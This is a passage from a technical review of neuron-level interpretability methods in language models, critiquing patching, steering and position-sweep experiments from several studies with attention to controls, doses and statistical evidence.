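Arora and colleagues had shown that small sets of neurons can carry the intermediate step of a question like this. Yavuz wanted to know how many of the neurons in such a set are necessary, and whether a different set could serve the same purpose.

Each of the 12 neurons can be either patched or left alone, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. That is few enough to test every one. For each subset S, Yavuz measured

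Δ(S) = original margin − margin with the neurons in S patched

The answer flips if Δ(S) is larger than the original margin. A flipping subset is minimal if no smaller subset within it flips the answer.

Flipping the answer rarely required the full group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. Across all the questions whose answers the full group flipped, the median size of the smallest subset was four neurons in Qwen and two in each of the other models. A single neuron was enough in 8 of the 28 cases. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found no task in which replacing one neuron's activation changed the answer.

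The effects built up gradually. A subset's effect was close to 80% of the sum of its members' separate effects, and only about 1% of pairs departed from addition by more than Yavuz's threshold. The calculations used low-precision numbers, so they could have missed smaller interactions. Adding up single-neuron results would therefore give a usable estimate of a group's effect here, though about a quarter too high.

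Two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer for 3 of 10 flipped questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Whether two such subsets exist depends on the model's confidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that patching four neurons separately lowers the margin by 2.0, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.5, and that the effects add. If the original margin is 3, the first two neurons flip the answer with a total of 3.6, and so do the last two with 3.3. If the margin is 6, flipping the answer takes all four neurons, which total 6.9, so there is no alternative set.

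Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Disjoint pairs existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results, so the exact contrast is exploratory, though the arithmetic makes some such relationship likely.

Changing either of the disjoint sets alone is enough to lose the original answer, so that answer depends on both sets keeping roughly their original activations. The sets are therefore not spare copies of each other. If one could compensate for changes to the other, changing only one would leave the answer intact. A researcher can flip the answer with more than one choice of neurons, so a statement like "these 18 neurons turn Scar into Simba" may also be true of several other groups in the same model.

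These findings apply only within the 12 chosen neurons, and there could be alternatives outside them. Yavuz also identified the disjoint sets from the margin without checking what the model wrote. The paper checked small subsets by generating text only for Qwen's Lion King question, where each of the four subsets produced "Simba" but all four included the same two neurons.

### Sources from unrelated questions

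If the patched neurons carry only the bridge, then activations from a question about something else should not move the model from "Scar" toward "Simba". Yavuz tried this by patching each group with its activations from a different two-step question. The margin fell by a median of 85% of its original value in Qwen, 92% in Llama and 85% in Gemma. With the matching first-step question as the source, the falls were 152%, 189% and 182%. (Anything above 100% flips the answer.)

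So an unrelated source produced about half the effect. Yavuz therefore doesn't claim that the groups carry the bridge exclusively, and concludes that patching has some of its effect by disrupting the correct answer. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95% interval in Qwen from 2% to 140%.

The matching source was a one-step question and the unrelated source was a two-step question about a different subject, so some of the gap between their effects could come from the type of question. A first-step question about another subject, such as "Who is the main character of Finding Nemo?", would be a better comparison. Reporting the "Simba" logit separately would also help, since a fall in the margin might mean only that "Scar" had become less likely.

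In another experiment, Yavuz took the 12 neurons chosen for one question and patched them in a different two-step question, using the new question's first step as the source prompt. The margin fell by only 18% in Qwen, 9% in Llama and 11% in Gemma. If the neurons had a general function, such as moving the model from the first step to the second, patching them should have had a large effect here too. They seem to be specific to the subject of the original question, unlike the neurons for capital questions, which mattered in the same way for every question.

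### Neurons that respond to false examples

In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used patching to study why models follow a false theory when the prompt contains worked examples of it. They built a benchmark from 700 false theories in seven subjects, including physics, history and computer science. Each prompt presents a theory, gives several examples that follow it, and then asks a question about the real world. Each question has a "reality" answer and a "context" answer, which follows from the false theory.

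The neuron analysis used Qwen3-4B Base and paired each full prompt with a version that lacked the examples. It used 486 of the 695 usable theories to find neurons and reserved the other 209 for the intervention. The analysis looked at the last input position before the two answers diverge. For example, if the answers were 24 and 26 and the model wrote one digit at a time, that position would be the shared "2".

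They searched layers 24 to 35 for neurons whose activation rose when the examples were present and which directly pushed toward the context answer. The change also had to have the same sign in at least 60% of the discovery cases. They ranked the neurons that qualified by

score = |average direct push| × (mean change ÷ standard deviation of the change) × sign consistency

Requiring the activation to rise is hard to justify, because the sign of a neuron's raw activation is partly a convention. The search therefore excluded neurons that had the role it was meant to find but the opposite sign.

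In the held-out prompts, Li and colleagues replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from the version without examples. They measured how far the margin moved toward the reality answer, and did the same with five sets of control neurons for each target set:

| Neurons replaced | Gain for the reality answer (logits) | Range over five control sets |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | +0.024 | −0.005 to +0.006 |
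| Top 20 | +0.047 | +0.001 to +0.012 |
| Top 50 | +0.069 | −0.020 to +0.011 |

The chosen neurons produced a larger gain than every control set, and the gain grew with the number of neurons. But the largest gain raises the probability of the reality answer relative to the context answer by only about 7%. Li and colleagues report a standard error of 0.035, which would put that gain about two standard errors above zero. With five control sets, the rank p-value can't be lower than 1/6. The result is weak evidence of a causal role, though it comes from a properly separated set of prompts. Li and colleagues claim only that the results are consistent with a "partially concentrated" pathway in the late layers.

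The controls came from the same layers and had a similar standardised change, which is the mean change divided by its standard deviation. Neurons matched this way can still differ in the size of their change. A neuron whose change averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a standardised change of 0.4, and so does one whose change averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 2.5. If their output vectors are equally long, replacement typically changes the second neuron's output ten times as much as the first's.

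Neuron 1057 in layer 34 ranked first because its direct push was about 13 times that of the third-ranked neuron, although its standardised change was smaller. A control matched to it on standardised change could easily receive a far smaller disturbance. The procedure also ignored the sign of the standardised change when choosing controls and didn't match support.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing the examples also shortens the prompt and changes its format. A source prompt with the same number of examples, in the same format but following the true rule, could separate these effects. If activations from that prompt helped the reality answer as much as those from the prompt without examples, length and format would be unlikely explanations.

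### Repair without transfer

Zeroing a neuron's activation at a single position and then writing back the original value is the same as doing nothing. This test therefore gives no evidence about the neuron's content, and even the constant neurons in Yavuz's first study would pass it perfectly.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used a more informative version on attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke zeroed a head at every token, then restored it throughout either the prompt or the answer. This shows when the model needs the head, but not what information the head carries. To test what it carries, Quirke moved the head's output from a prompt for one computation into a prompt for another.

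Questions about adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the clearest example. Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head at the prompt tokens reversed 82% of the effect of removing it, compared with 6% at the answer tokens. A simple classifier could also identify the type of task from the selected heads' outputs. These results are consistent with the idea that the leading head signals whether to add or subtract.

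When Quirke moved that head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 in the control, where the output came from another subtraction prompt. The first increase is therefore not evidence that the head transferred addition, and the head had instead carried over something about the prompt in general.

In the other cases, either the same thing happened or the transfer had no effect. For questions about digits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, restoring one head's output in the prompt repaired all the damage, but moving that output to another prompt changed the log-probability of the other computation by only 0.001. Quirke's main comparison includes eight heads or groups of heads that the models needed while processing the prompt, and none passed the transfer test. The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15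 combinations of model and task.

A failed transfer doesn't prove that the content is absent, because the method might be unable to detect it. Quirke checked this by adding a known task direction to the residual stream of prompts that left the task unclear, which raised success on comparison questions from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention could override the prompt, but only one of three training runs had produced a compact state to use. The failed tests involved attention heads in a full-sized model with a competing instruction, and neither check covered that combination. Nobody has shown that neurons behave the same way in this test.

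Quirke also used source prompts that had the same answer but required different computations. Suppose the test prompt is 9 − 4 and the source is 9 + 4. If the patch makes "13" more likely, it may have transferred the addition operation or just the answer. Using 20 − 7 as the source distinguishes these possibilities, because its answer is also 13 but it requires subtraction.

Yavuz's Lion King experiment has this ambiguity. At the last token of "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model is about to write "Simba". The patched neurons might represent Simba as a step in the reasoning, or they might only promote "Simba" as the next word. A test could use a source prompt with a different second step and an answer other than the one the patch is meant to produce. For example, one could patch activations from "On which continent is the country where the Pyramids of Giza are?" into "What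 is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is?" If the answer became "Cairo", the neurons must have carried the country, because neither prompt would normally lead to that word.

### Crossing neurons with source prompts

The comparisons so far vary either the neurons or the source prompt. A test of what information the neurons carry should vary both, to measure how much of the effect an unrelated source prompt would produce and whether replacing the activations of other neurons would have the same effect.

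Suppose a researcher wants to test whether 12 neurons carry Simba. The test prompt is the two-step question about his father's killer, and the relevant source asks who the main character of *The Lion King* is. The irrelevant source asks the same about *Finding Nemo*. The table gives the average fall in logit("Scar") − logit("Simba"), with invented numbers:

| | Relevant source (*The Lion King*) | Irrelevant source (*Finding Nemo*) |
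|---|---|---|
| Target neurons | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Matched control neurons | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With the relevant source alone, the excess effect is 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5. The irrelevant source has an excess effect of 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, which can't be due to information about Simba. The part that depends on the content of the source is the difference:

(4.0 − 0.5) − (1.8 − 0.4) = 2.1

A result like Yavuz's for capital questions would have small numbers in all four cells, even though zeroing the target neurons has a large effect. If both numbers in the target row were about 4.0, the neurons would be sensitive to replacement but not specifically to Simba, much like Quirke's head for clock times. If all four numbers were large, almost any replacement at that token would disturb the answer.

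Control neurons need to be matched separately for each source prompt. The two source prompts should also change the target neurons' activations by similar amounts. Otherwise, the *Finding Nemo* prompt might have a smaller effect only because it changes those activations less.

This last condition works for a group but not for a single neuron. A group of 12 can change by the same total amount in many different patterns, and only some of them may favour "Simba". A single neuron has only one activation to replace, so if that activation is 1.7 on both source prompts, the two interventions are identical and have the same effect. For one neuron, the researcher should leave the difference between the sources unmatched and report the neuron's activation on many prompts of each kind. The neuron can carry information about Simba only if those activations differ, and the two-by-two comparison tests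 whether the model's answer depends on that difference.

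## Steering and scaling neurons at a position

In steering, the researcher chooses the neuron's activation, whereas a replacement test can use only activations that the neuron has on other prompts. The researcher can raise or lower the activation by different amounts and check whether the output changes accordingly.

### Three ways to change an activation

Steering code does one of three things to the activation a at the chosen position:

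- Adding a fixed amount d gives a + d.
- Multiplying by a factor k gives k × a.
- Fixing the activation at a value v gives v, whatever it was before.

Some papers use "injection" for adding and others use it for fixing, so it is safer to go by the formula than by the name. The operators can have very different effects on the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's output vector has length 0.5, and its activation is −2.4 on one prompt and 0 on another:

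| Operator | New activation on the first prompt | Length of the change | New activation on the second prompt | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add −1 | −3.4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 2 | −4.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fix at −4 | −4 | 0.8 | −4 | 2.0 |

Multiplication leaves an inactive neuron inactive, whereas the other two operators activate it. Multiplying by 0 is the same as zero ablation, and multiplying by a negative factor reverses the activation's sign. A factor above 1 strengthens a neuron of either polarity, but addition strengthens a neuron with negative polarity only if the added amount is negative.

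The choice of operator also affects the controls. With addition, the disturbance has length |d| · ‖w‖, so the researcher can give every control neuron a disturbance of exactly the same length by choosing d to suit the length of its output vector. The control's activation and support don't affect this length, though they do affect how unusual the new value is. With multiplication, the length is |k − 1| · |a| · ‖w‖, so a control that is inactive at that token isn't disturbed.

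### What the hypothesis predicts

Take the invented "Austin" neuron from the worked example, whose activation averages −2.4 when active and whose removal lowers the margin between "Austin" and "Texas" by 0.90. If the hypothesis is true, adding different amounts at the last prompt token might give results like these (also invented):

| Amount added | New activation | Target's effect on the margin | Controls' average effect |
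|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | −4.8 | +0.70 | +0.15 |
| −1.2 | −3.6 | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| +1.2 | −1.2 | −0.45 | −0.10 |
| +2.4 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.20 |

Adding to the neurons' activations shifts the margin named in the hypothesis, and reversing the sign of the added amount shifts it the other way. Larger amounts have larger effects, and an equal disturbance to control neurons has a smaller effect. This pattern would be unlikely if the position were merely sensitive to any disturbance.

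The pattern should hold only over some range of doses, because a large enough push in any direction will overwhelm the rest of the computation. The reversal also shows up more reliably in a margin than in text. For example, if pushing a neuron one way can switch a model's answers from English to Chinese, pushing it the other way cannot make the text of an answer that is already in English any more English.

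### Restoring facts at a placeholder token

The clearest result from steering neurons only at chosen positions concerns neurons that each seem to stand for one person, place or title. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) call these neurons "entity cells" and look for one for each of 200 well-known entities.

To find them, they put each name into templates such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to z, its distance from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, measured in standard deviations. The score was

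(average z)² ÷ standard deviation of z

which favours neurons that are strongly and consistently active for that name. Squaring the average means that neurons of either polarity can qualify. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities.

They then screened these neurons by multiplying their activations by factors from 1 down to −3. For the Obama neuron, number 10941 in layer 2, a factor of −3 reduced the recall score for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed the screen. The code scaled the neuron at every token rather than at a chosen position. A factor of −3 also reverses the activation instead of removing it, a change of four times its original size, so the loss of recall shows that the neuron can block the facts, but not that recall depends on it.

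The injection test was restricted to one position. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At the X token, they set the activations in the neuron's layer to their averages over many entities. They then fixed the chosen neuron at

m + α(v − m)

where m is its average over entities, v is its value when the prompt contains the real name, and α is the dose. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. They used the 109 questions that the model got right by this standard when it saw the name.

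| What happened at the X token | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average activations only | 1.8% |
| Average activations plus the neuron for a different entity | 1.8% |
| Average activations plus the neuron for the right entity | 63.3% |

That is about 69 questions, compared with two in each control. The wrong-neuron control is a good one because its neurons ranked top for other entities in the same search. The search method and the early layers therefore can't explain the gap. The average activations can't explain it either, because they were the same in all three conditions.

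The 63.3% is probably too high, because the researchers tried nine doses from 1 to 200 for each entity and reported the best result, which they acknowledge could be optimistic. A dose of 200 moves the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name would. They also don't report whether the right and wrong neurons changed the residual stream by similar amounts. The near-zero score for wrong neurons makes it unlikely that the result is only luck, but choosing the dose on some questions and testing it on others would give a fairer figure.

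It is also unclear whether all these neurons represent entities. The search found one neuron for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy. It looked only at the last token of each name, so some neurons may respond to a word rather than to the entity it refers to. But the search also found one neuron for both "FBI" and its full name, and one for "Paris" in several scripts.

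The effect was much weaker in most other models. A stricter test required a clear improvement over both no injection and the wrong neuron. Among neurons that passed the screen, 75 of 131 met this test in Qwen2.5-7B, 23 of 37 in OLMo-7B, 12 of 33 in OpenLLaMA-7B, and 5 of 40 in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

### Scaling neurons in questions about capitals

For the question about the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues steered the model by multiplying the activations in each group of neurons by one factor, chosen between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. This is more informative than just any wrong answer, because suppressing a group that merely supported the whole computation could just as easily have produced "Texas" or something unrelated.

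They scaled the activation of neuron L23/N8079-, which could turn capitals into states, by nine factors from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. This gives a dose curve for each answer. But they tried no negative factors, so the curves don't show what happens when the activation changes sign.

The larger gap is that Arora and colleagues report no control neurons for the steering experiments. Scaling another layer 23 neuron with an equally large contribution might also weaken "Austin", and "Texas" might be the model's usual second choice. They also don't say which tokens they steered. The prompts ended with "Answer:", so a repeat that steers only one token would naturally use the colon.

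A short exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B changed neuron activations only at the last prompt token. Its two prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and of the state containing San Francisco. The researcher subtracted each neuron's activation on the Dallas prompt from its activation on the San Francisco prompt, multiplied the difference by a dose, and added the result to the Dallas activation. A dose of 1 is therefore the same as patching in the San Francisco activation. The researcher also used this difference to rank neurons by attribution.

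Steering sets of these neurons made the model prefer "Sacramento" to "Austin" in 9 of 12 runs. The effect grew as the dose rose from 0.25 to 1, then levelled off or shrank slightly. Subtracting the differences instead of adding them reversed the effect in all 12 runs. Steering random neurons had almost no effect, and steering at the wrong position had a weaker effect than steering at the right one. These are the right checks, but as in Yavuz's experiments, the random neurons probably received smaller changes.

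The results for neuron 3428 in layer 18 were less clear. Adding between 0.25 and 2 to its activation raised the margin between "Austin" and "the" by roughly 0.1 logits, but larger changes in either direction lowered it sharply. A researcher who tested only large changes would have concluded that the neuron suppresses "Austin" or that any change there does damage. The effect also depended on which alternative "Austin" was compared with. Zeroing the neuron lowered the margin between "Austin" and "Dallas" but raised the one between "Austin" and "Sacramento". With effects this small and no matched controls, it is hard to say that this neuron affects the answer more than other neurons would.

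### Why a fixed dose can mislead

Adding 100 to a neuron's activation may do nothing or may turn the output into repetitive nonsense, depending on the neuron. Liu (2026) explains this in *Leverage Is Not Reach* by measuring the size of the intervention relative to the residual stream.

Let r be the residual stream at the neuron's layer, w the neuron's output vector and t the amount added to the activation. The stream becomes r + t w. Later layers normalise the stream before they read it, which removes its length and keeps its direction. What matters to them is therefore how far the addition turns the stream toward w. Liu calls the dose at which the addition is as long as the stream itself the coherence budget:

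B = ‖r‖ ÷ ‖w‖

If w is perpendicular to r, which is nearly true for most neurons, the alignment between the new stream and w is

cos θ = g ÷ √(1 + g²), where g = t ÷ B

The alignment is 0 with no dose, about 0.71 when the dose equals the budget, and close to 1 when w dominates the stream. The behaviour changes at an alignment called the trigger, and the text collapses into repetition or scrambled words at an alignment called the ceiling. A neuron can control the behaviour while the text stays coherent only if the trigger is lower than the ceiling. The doses that produce alignments between the two form the neuron's control window.

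Two of Liu's examples have wide windows. Adding to neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B makes the model answer English prompts in Chinese. Its trigger is 0.32 (a dose of about 0.34 times the budget) and its ceiling is 0.84 (about 1.55 times the budget). Adding to neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply when prompted to add. Its trigger is 0.3 to 0.4, and its ceiling is also 0.84.

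Suppose a neuron has the same window as the first of these, the stream has length 100 and the neuron's output vector has length 0.5. The budget is then 200:

| Amount added | Share of the budget | Alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.10 | No visible change |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Coherent answers in Chinese |
| 400 | 2 | 0.89 | Collapse |

A researcher who used one fixed dose would judge this neuron useless, effective or destructive depending on the dose chosen. A fixed dose also makes comparisons between neurons unfair. If another neuron in the layer has an output vector of length 2, its limit is only 50, so adding 100 would exceed it.

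The ceiling also depends on the model. Collapse occurred at roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times the budget in the Qwen and Llama models, but at 0.31 times the budget in Gemma. Gemma 2 and 3 also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how far one neuron's activation can move the stream. So in those models, raising a neuron's activation is not equivalent to adding its output vector directly to the stream.

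Liu admits that the rule is close to a definition, since coherent control just means that the behaviour changes before the text collapses. The rule becomes useful if one can predict the window. So far, only the ceiling can be predicted fairly well from the weights and an ordinary run of the model. The trigger still has to be measured or estimated from similar behaviours. The predictions were right for 11 of 15 new neurons, while guessing "controllable" every time would have been right for 10. The account is more useful for choosing doses than for identifying controlling neurons.

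The comparison with controls is stronger. For each of the two neurons, Liu tested ten random neurons from the same layer with similar budgets to equalise the disturbance. At suitable doses, the chosen neurons changed the behaviour on every prompt, and the language neuron switched the output to Chinese even when the prompt required English. None of the 20 random neurons ever changed the behaviour. The English stayed coherent and the addition correct, so the controls didn't fail merely because the text had collapsed. With ten controls, each neuron's rank p-value can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, but such a complete contrast is still convincing.

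These tests probably steered the neuron at more than one position, because the steering seems to have continued while the model wrote. When Liu stopped steering partway, multiplication mostly reverted to addition, but the Chinese text usually continued. The neuron did not have to stay active for the Chinese to continue, since the model also carried on in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when its answer already began in Chinese and there was no steering at all. A brief intervention can therefore have a lasting effect just because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input.

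Both neurons also had to reach alignments far above their normal ones. In ordinary text, most neurons contribute so little to the stream that their alignment is close to zero. Steering at an alignment of 0.3 or more shows what a neuron can make the model do, which may differ from what it does at its usual activation. The same caution applies to the largest doses that Yona and colleagues injected.

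### Steering hallucination neurons

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Two studies found that steering neurons that predict hallucinations gave little or no control over hallucinations.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested four models on four sets of medical questions. A simple classifier that read the activations in one layer distinguished hallucinated answers from correct ones with scores of 0.77 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five hundred random neurons did almost as well as the best selection, so the information was spread widely through the layer.

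Steering the selected neurons produced an average "swing" in the output of 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference of 0.0042 (95% interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). The study doesn't define the unit, but it is probably a proportion of answers, so 0.012 would be 1.2 percentage points. The probability of a correct answer showed no clear trend as the dose increased. After correction for multiple testing, targeted steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

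The choice of neurons may have been part of the problem. Vankadaru and colleagues describe steering the neurons that contributed most to the MLP's output, but those are not necessarily the neurons that differ between hallucinated and correct answers. Activation size has also already proved a poor guide to causal importance.

The classifier may also have partly learned to recognise the question set. The model Meditron-7B hallucinated on 71% and 74% of questions in the two exam sets but on only 5% in another set. The classifier scored 0.80 overall on this model but only about 0.6 within the exam sets. There would be no obvious reason to expect neurons that help identify the question set to control whether an answer is correct. This explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less well, since the classifier scored 0.79 and 0.86 on that model within the exam sets.

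*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports a significant effect, discussed earlier, from suppressing its chosen neurons. The study also doubled their activations, and the accuracies at all three factors tell a different story:

| | Multiply by 0 | Unmodified | Multiply by 2 | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 9 neurons | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, 7 neurons | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

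If these neurons promoted hallucination, suppressing them should have raised accuracy and doubling them should have lowered it. Instead, both changes lowered accuracy in both models. The selection method can also pick neurons that are more active during correct answers, so a mixed group might have no consistent effect in either direction. General disturbance to the models could also explain the drops in accuracy, but the study didn't check whether performance on other tasks fell too.

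The random column has only one score per model, and the study doesn't report which scaling factor produced it. If the random neurons were suppressed, then suppressing the chosen neurons left accuracy 1.0 point lower than suppressing random ones in Gemma and 2.7 points lower in MedGemma. The study didn't test these gaps or report uncertainty for the random scores. A paired comparison on the same questions would show whether the gaps are larger than expected by chance.

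Only two of the interventions in this section were clearly restricted to a position:

| Study | Operator | Where | Control neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues, injection | Fix | Placeholder token only | Neurons for other entities |
| Yona and colleagues, suppression | Multiply | Every token | None; tested another entity instead |
| Arora and colleagues | Multiply | Not spelled out | None |
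| Exploratory Gemma-2-2B project | Add | Last prompt token | Random neurons |
| Liu | Add | Apparently throughout the answer | Same layer, equal disturbance |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Not specified | Not stated | Random neurons |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Multiply | No restriction stated | Random neurons from the same layers |

### Reading a null result

A failure to steer the output is evidence against a hypothesis only if the experiment could have detected the effect. Before interpreting a null result, the researcher should run the same code at the same position on a neuron or direction already known to change this output. They should also increase the steering strength until the text starts to break down. If neither test changes the output, the hook may be in the wrong place.

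Vankadaru and colleagues report no such positive control. They argue that the flat response to larger doses shows that the steering wasn't too weak. But under Liu's account, the response would also be flat if every dose were below the trigger. Reporting each dose as a share of the coherence budget would make it easier to tell these explanations apart.

An effect that is "not significant" may be small or just poorly measured, and the interval helps show which. Suppose a researcher decides in advance that an excess effect below 0.2 logits is too small to matter. An interval from −0.05 to 0.09 around an estimate of 0.02 rules out an effect large enough to matter, but an interval from −0.60 to 0.64 around the same estimate does not.

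Vankadaru and colleagues' interval is fairly narrow. On their measure, an average advantage of more than about 0.01 over random neurons is unlikely under the tested conditions. Yet an advantage of 0.0096 would be larger than the random neurons' whole effect, so the chosen neurons could still have had twice the effect. The 16 separate comparisons are less informative. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had hallucinated on only 89 questions, so a 20% test set would contain about 18. Steering would have had to correct a large share of those for a test to detect an effect.

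Redundancy can also hide a neuron's role. If hundreds of neurons carry the same information, changing a few may not change the answer because the rest still carry enough of it. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three question sets had activations that correlated strongly with those of neurons outside the selection. Steering a neuron together with the neurons it correlates strongly with would test whether they serve the same function.

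Overmatching, in which the control neurons have the same function as the target neurons, wouldn't explain Vankadaru and colleagues' result. If both groups controlled hallucination, both should have had large effects, but neither did.

Finally, the researcher may intervene at the wrong site or measure the output too early. In the medical models, the 50 neurons that best predicted hallucination at one token position had almost no overlap with the best 50 at another, so neurons chosen at one position may be poor targets at another. With Liu's multiplication neuron, the model wrote at least six tokens before any answer changed, even at the most effective of the 13 doses, and the product first appeared at the eighth. A researcher who measured only the next-token margin could have recorded no effect for a neuron that changed every answer. The language neuron changed the first token at most doses,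 but near its trigger the switch took up to 96 tokens.

If the positive control works, the interval is narrow, and changes to correlated neurons and nearby positions also have little effect, the researcher can conclude that changing the neuron at this token, within this range of doses, moves the chosen output by less than a stated amount. A neuron that fails every steering test at the last prompt token could still matter at the name in the middle of the question.

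## Comparing the same intervention at different positions

Researchers can find out where a neuron acts by running a position sweep, in which they repeat the same intervention on the same prompts at several token positions and compare the effects.

### Which positions to compare

Most studies choose from five kinds of position:

| Position | What an effect there suggests | Complication |
|---|---|---|
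| Content tokens, such as a name or a recording | The neuron helps the model process the evidence | The content may be one token or hundreds |
| Tokens after the content, such as the question and answer options | The neuron acts while the model relates the evidence to the question | Attention may already have copied evidence to these tokens |
| Final prompt token | The neuron acts just before the answer | Almost any disturbance here can reach the answer |
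| All tokens except the final one | The neuron's influence reaches the answer through attention | The intervention changes many activations at once |
| Generated tokens | The neuron acts while the model writes | Each changed word becomes input for later words |

The best position depends on the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) estimated the importance of connections between components in five models, and found 64–74% of the total importance at the position where the model makes its prediction. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that steering the tense and aspect of verbs worked best just before the model wrote the verb. Steering the prompt worked only when the task was to repeat a sentence.

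Liu's experiment with a language neuron showed that a brief intervention can have a lasting effect by changing the words the model produces. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) raises another possibility, that the intervention changes a lasting internal state. To tell these apart, a researcher could steer a prompt token, feed the model the continuation from an unsteered run, and check whether its predictions still shift. If they do, the changed words can't be the only cause.

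*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses a schema that labels each stretch of a prompt by its role, so that positions can be compared across prompts of different lengths. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, even though they have different numbers of tokens.

They also measured the errors caused by adding up importance scores over all positions. A component that helps at one token and hurts at another can score near zero, and a component with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token. In GPT-2 small, letting positive and negative scores cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when only the data changed. Adding up small effects across positions, instead of taking the largest, changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6%. These figures are for connections,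 but the same arithmetic applies to neurons.

### Controls at the same positions

When the intervention moves to a new position, the controls have to move with it, because some positions are more sensitive to intervention than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that zeroing a neuron lowers the margin by 0.90 at the last token and by 0.60 at a name, while zeroing its matched controls lowers the margin by 0.70 at the last token and by 0.05 at the name. The neuron's raw effect is larger at the last token, but its excess effect over the controls is larger at the name (0.55, compared with 0.20 at the last token). A researcher who ran controls only at the last token could not tell that the excess effect is larger at the name.

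Magnitude and support can differ from one position to another, so each position needs its own match.

Intervention strengths aren't comparable across positions either. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the maximum steering factor for a Gemma model was 50 at the last prompt token but 5 when the intervention covered every prompt token. For a Llama model, the maximums were 80 and 5. According to the paper, changing the position alters both the strength of the steering and the point at which the output becomes unstable.

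Another position control makes an equally large random change at several positions. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used sentences that mention one person twice and another once. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at four tokens, using random replacements of matched length, and compared an early stage of training with the finished model. All four positions affected the logit difference, but the effect changed sign between the two stages only at the second mention. This sign change is the evidence that the second mention was special, because an effect alone did not distinguish it from the other positions.

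Each position also adds another test, so it is better to explore many positions on the discovery prompts and choose one or two before running the held-out prompts.

To claim that a neuron acts more strongly at one position than at another, the researcher has to test the difference between the two excess effects, because that difference may not be significant even when one effect is significant and the other isn't.

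### Number agreement at two positions

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, provide a good example of neurons with different jobs at different tokens. They studied how Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model, chooses "are" rather than "is" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". They first used the attribution method RelP to score every neuron at each of the five tokens:

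| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score of any neuron (ignoring sign) | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

They then built a small circuit from ten neurons at the subject ("keys"), one attention head, and eight neurons at the last token. The subject neurons are strongly active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular ones. The attention head carries this information to the last token, where three of the eight neurons promote the correct verb and the other five oppose it.

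Replacing the whole circuit's activations with their averages lowered the margin between the correct and incorrect verb from 3.48 to 0.76, a fall of 78%. Replacing them with activations from the same sentence with a subject of the opposite number moved the margin to −2.29, a change 83% as large as the one from swapping the subject itself.

As a control, Yao and colleagues left the circuit alone and replaced the activations of all the other neurons, about 115,000, at the same two positions in the layers they were studying. The margin was 3.68 when the replacements came from sentences with the same number and 3.54 when they came from sentences with the opposite number, so the model wasn't just sensitive to any change at these tokens. The control neurons weren't matched individually to the target neurons, but replacing so many would normally be expected to disturb the model far more than replacing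 18.

The score for "to" shows why it is useful to test positions other than the subject. The two sentences in each pair have the same preposition, so any difference between them at that token must have come from the subject. By the end of training, the preposition contributed about half as much to the attention head's effect as the subject did, up from almost nothing early in training. The small circuit omits this route, and Yao and colleagues don't present the circuit as the complete mechanism.

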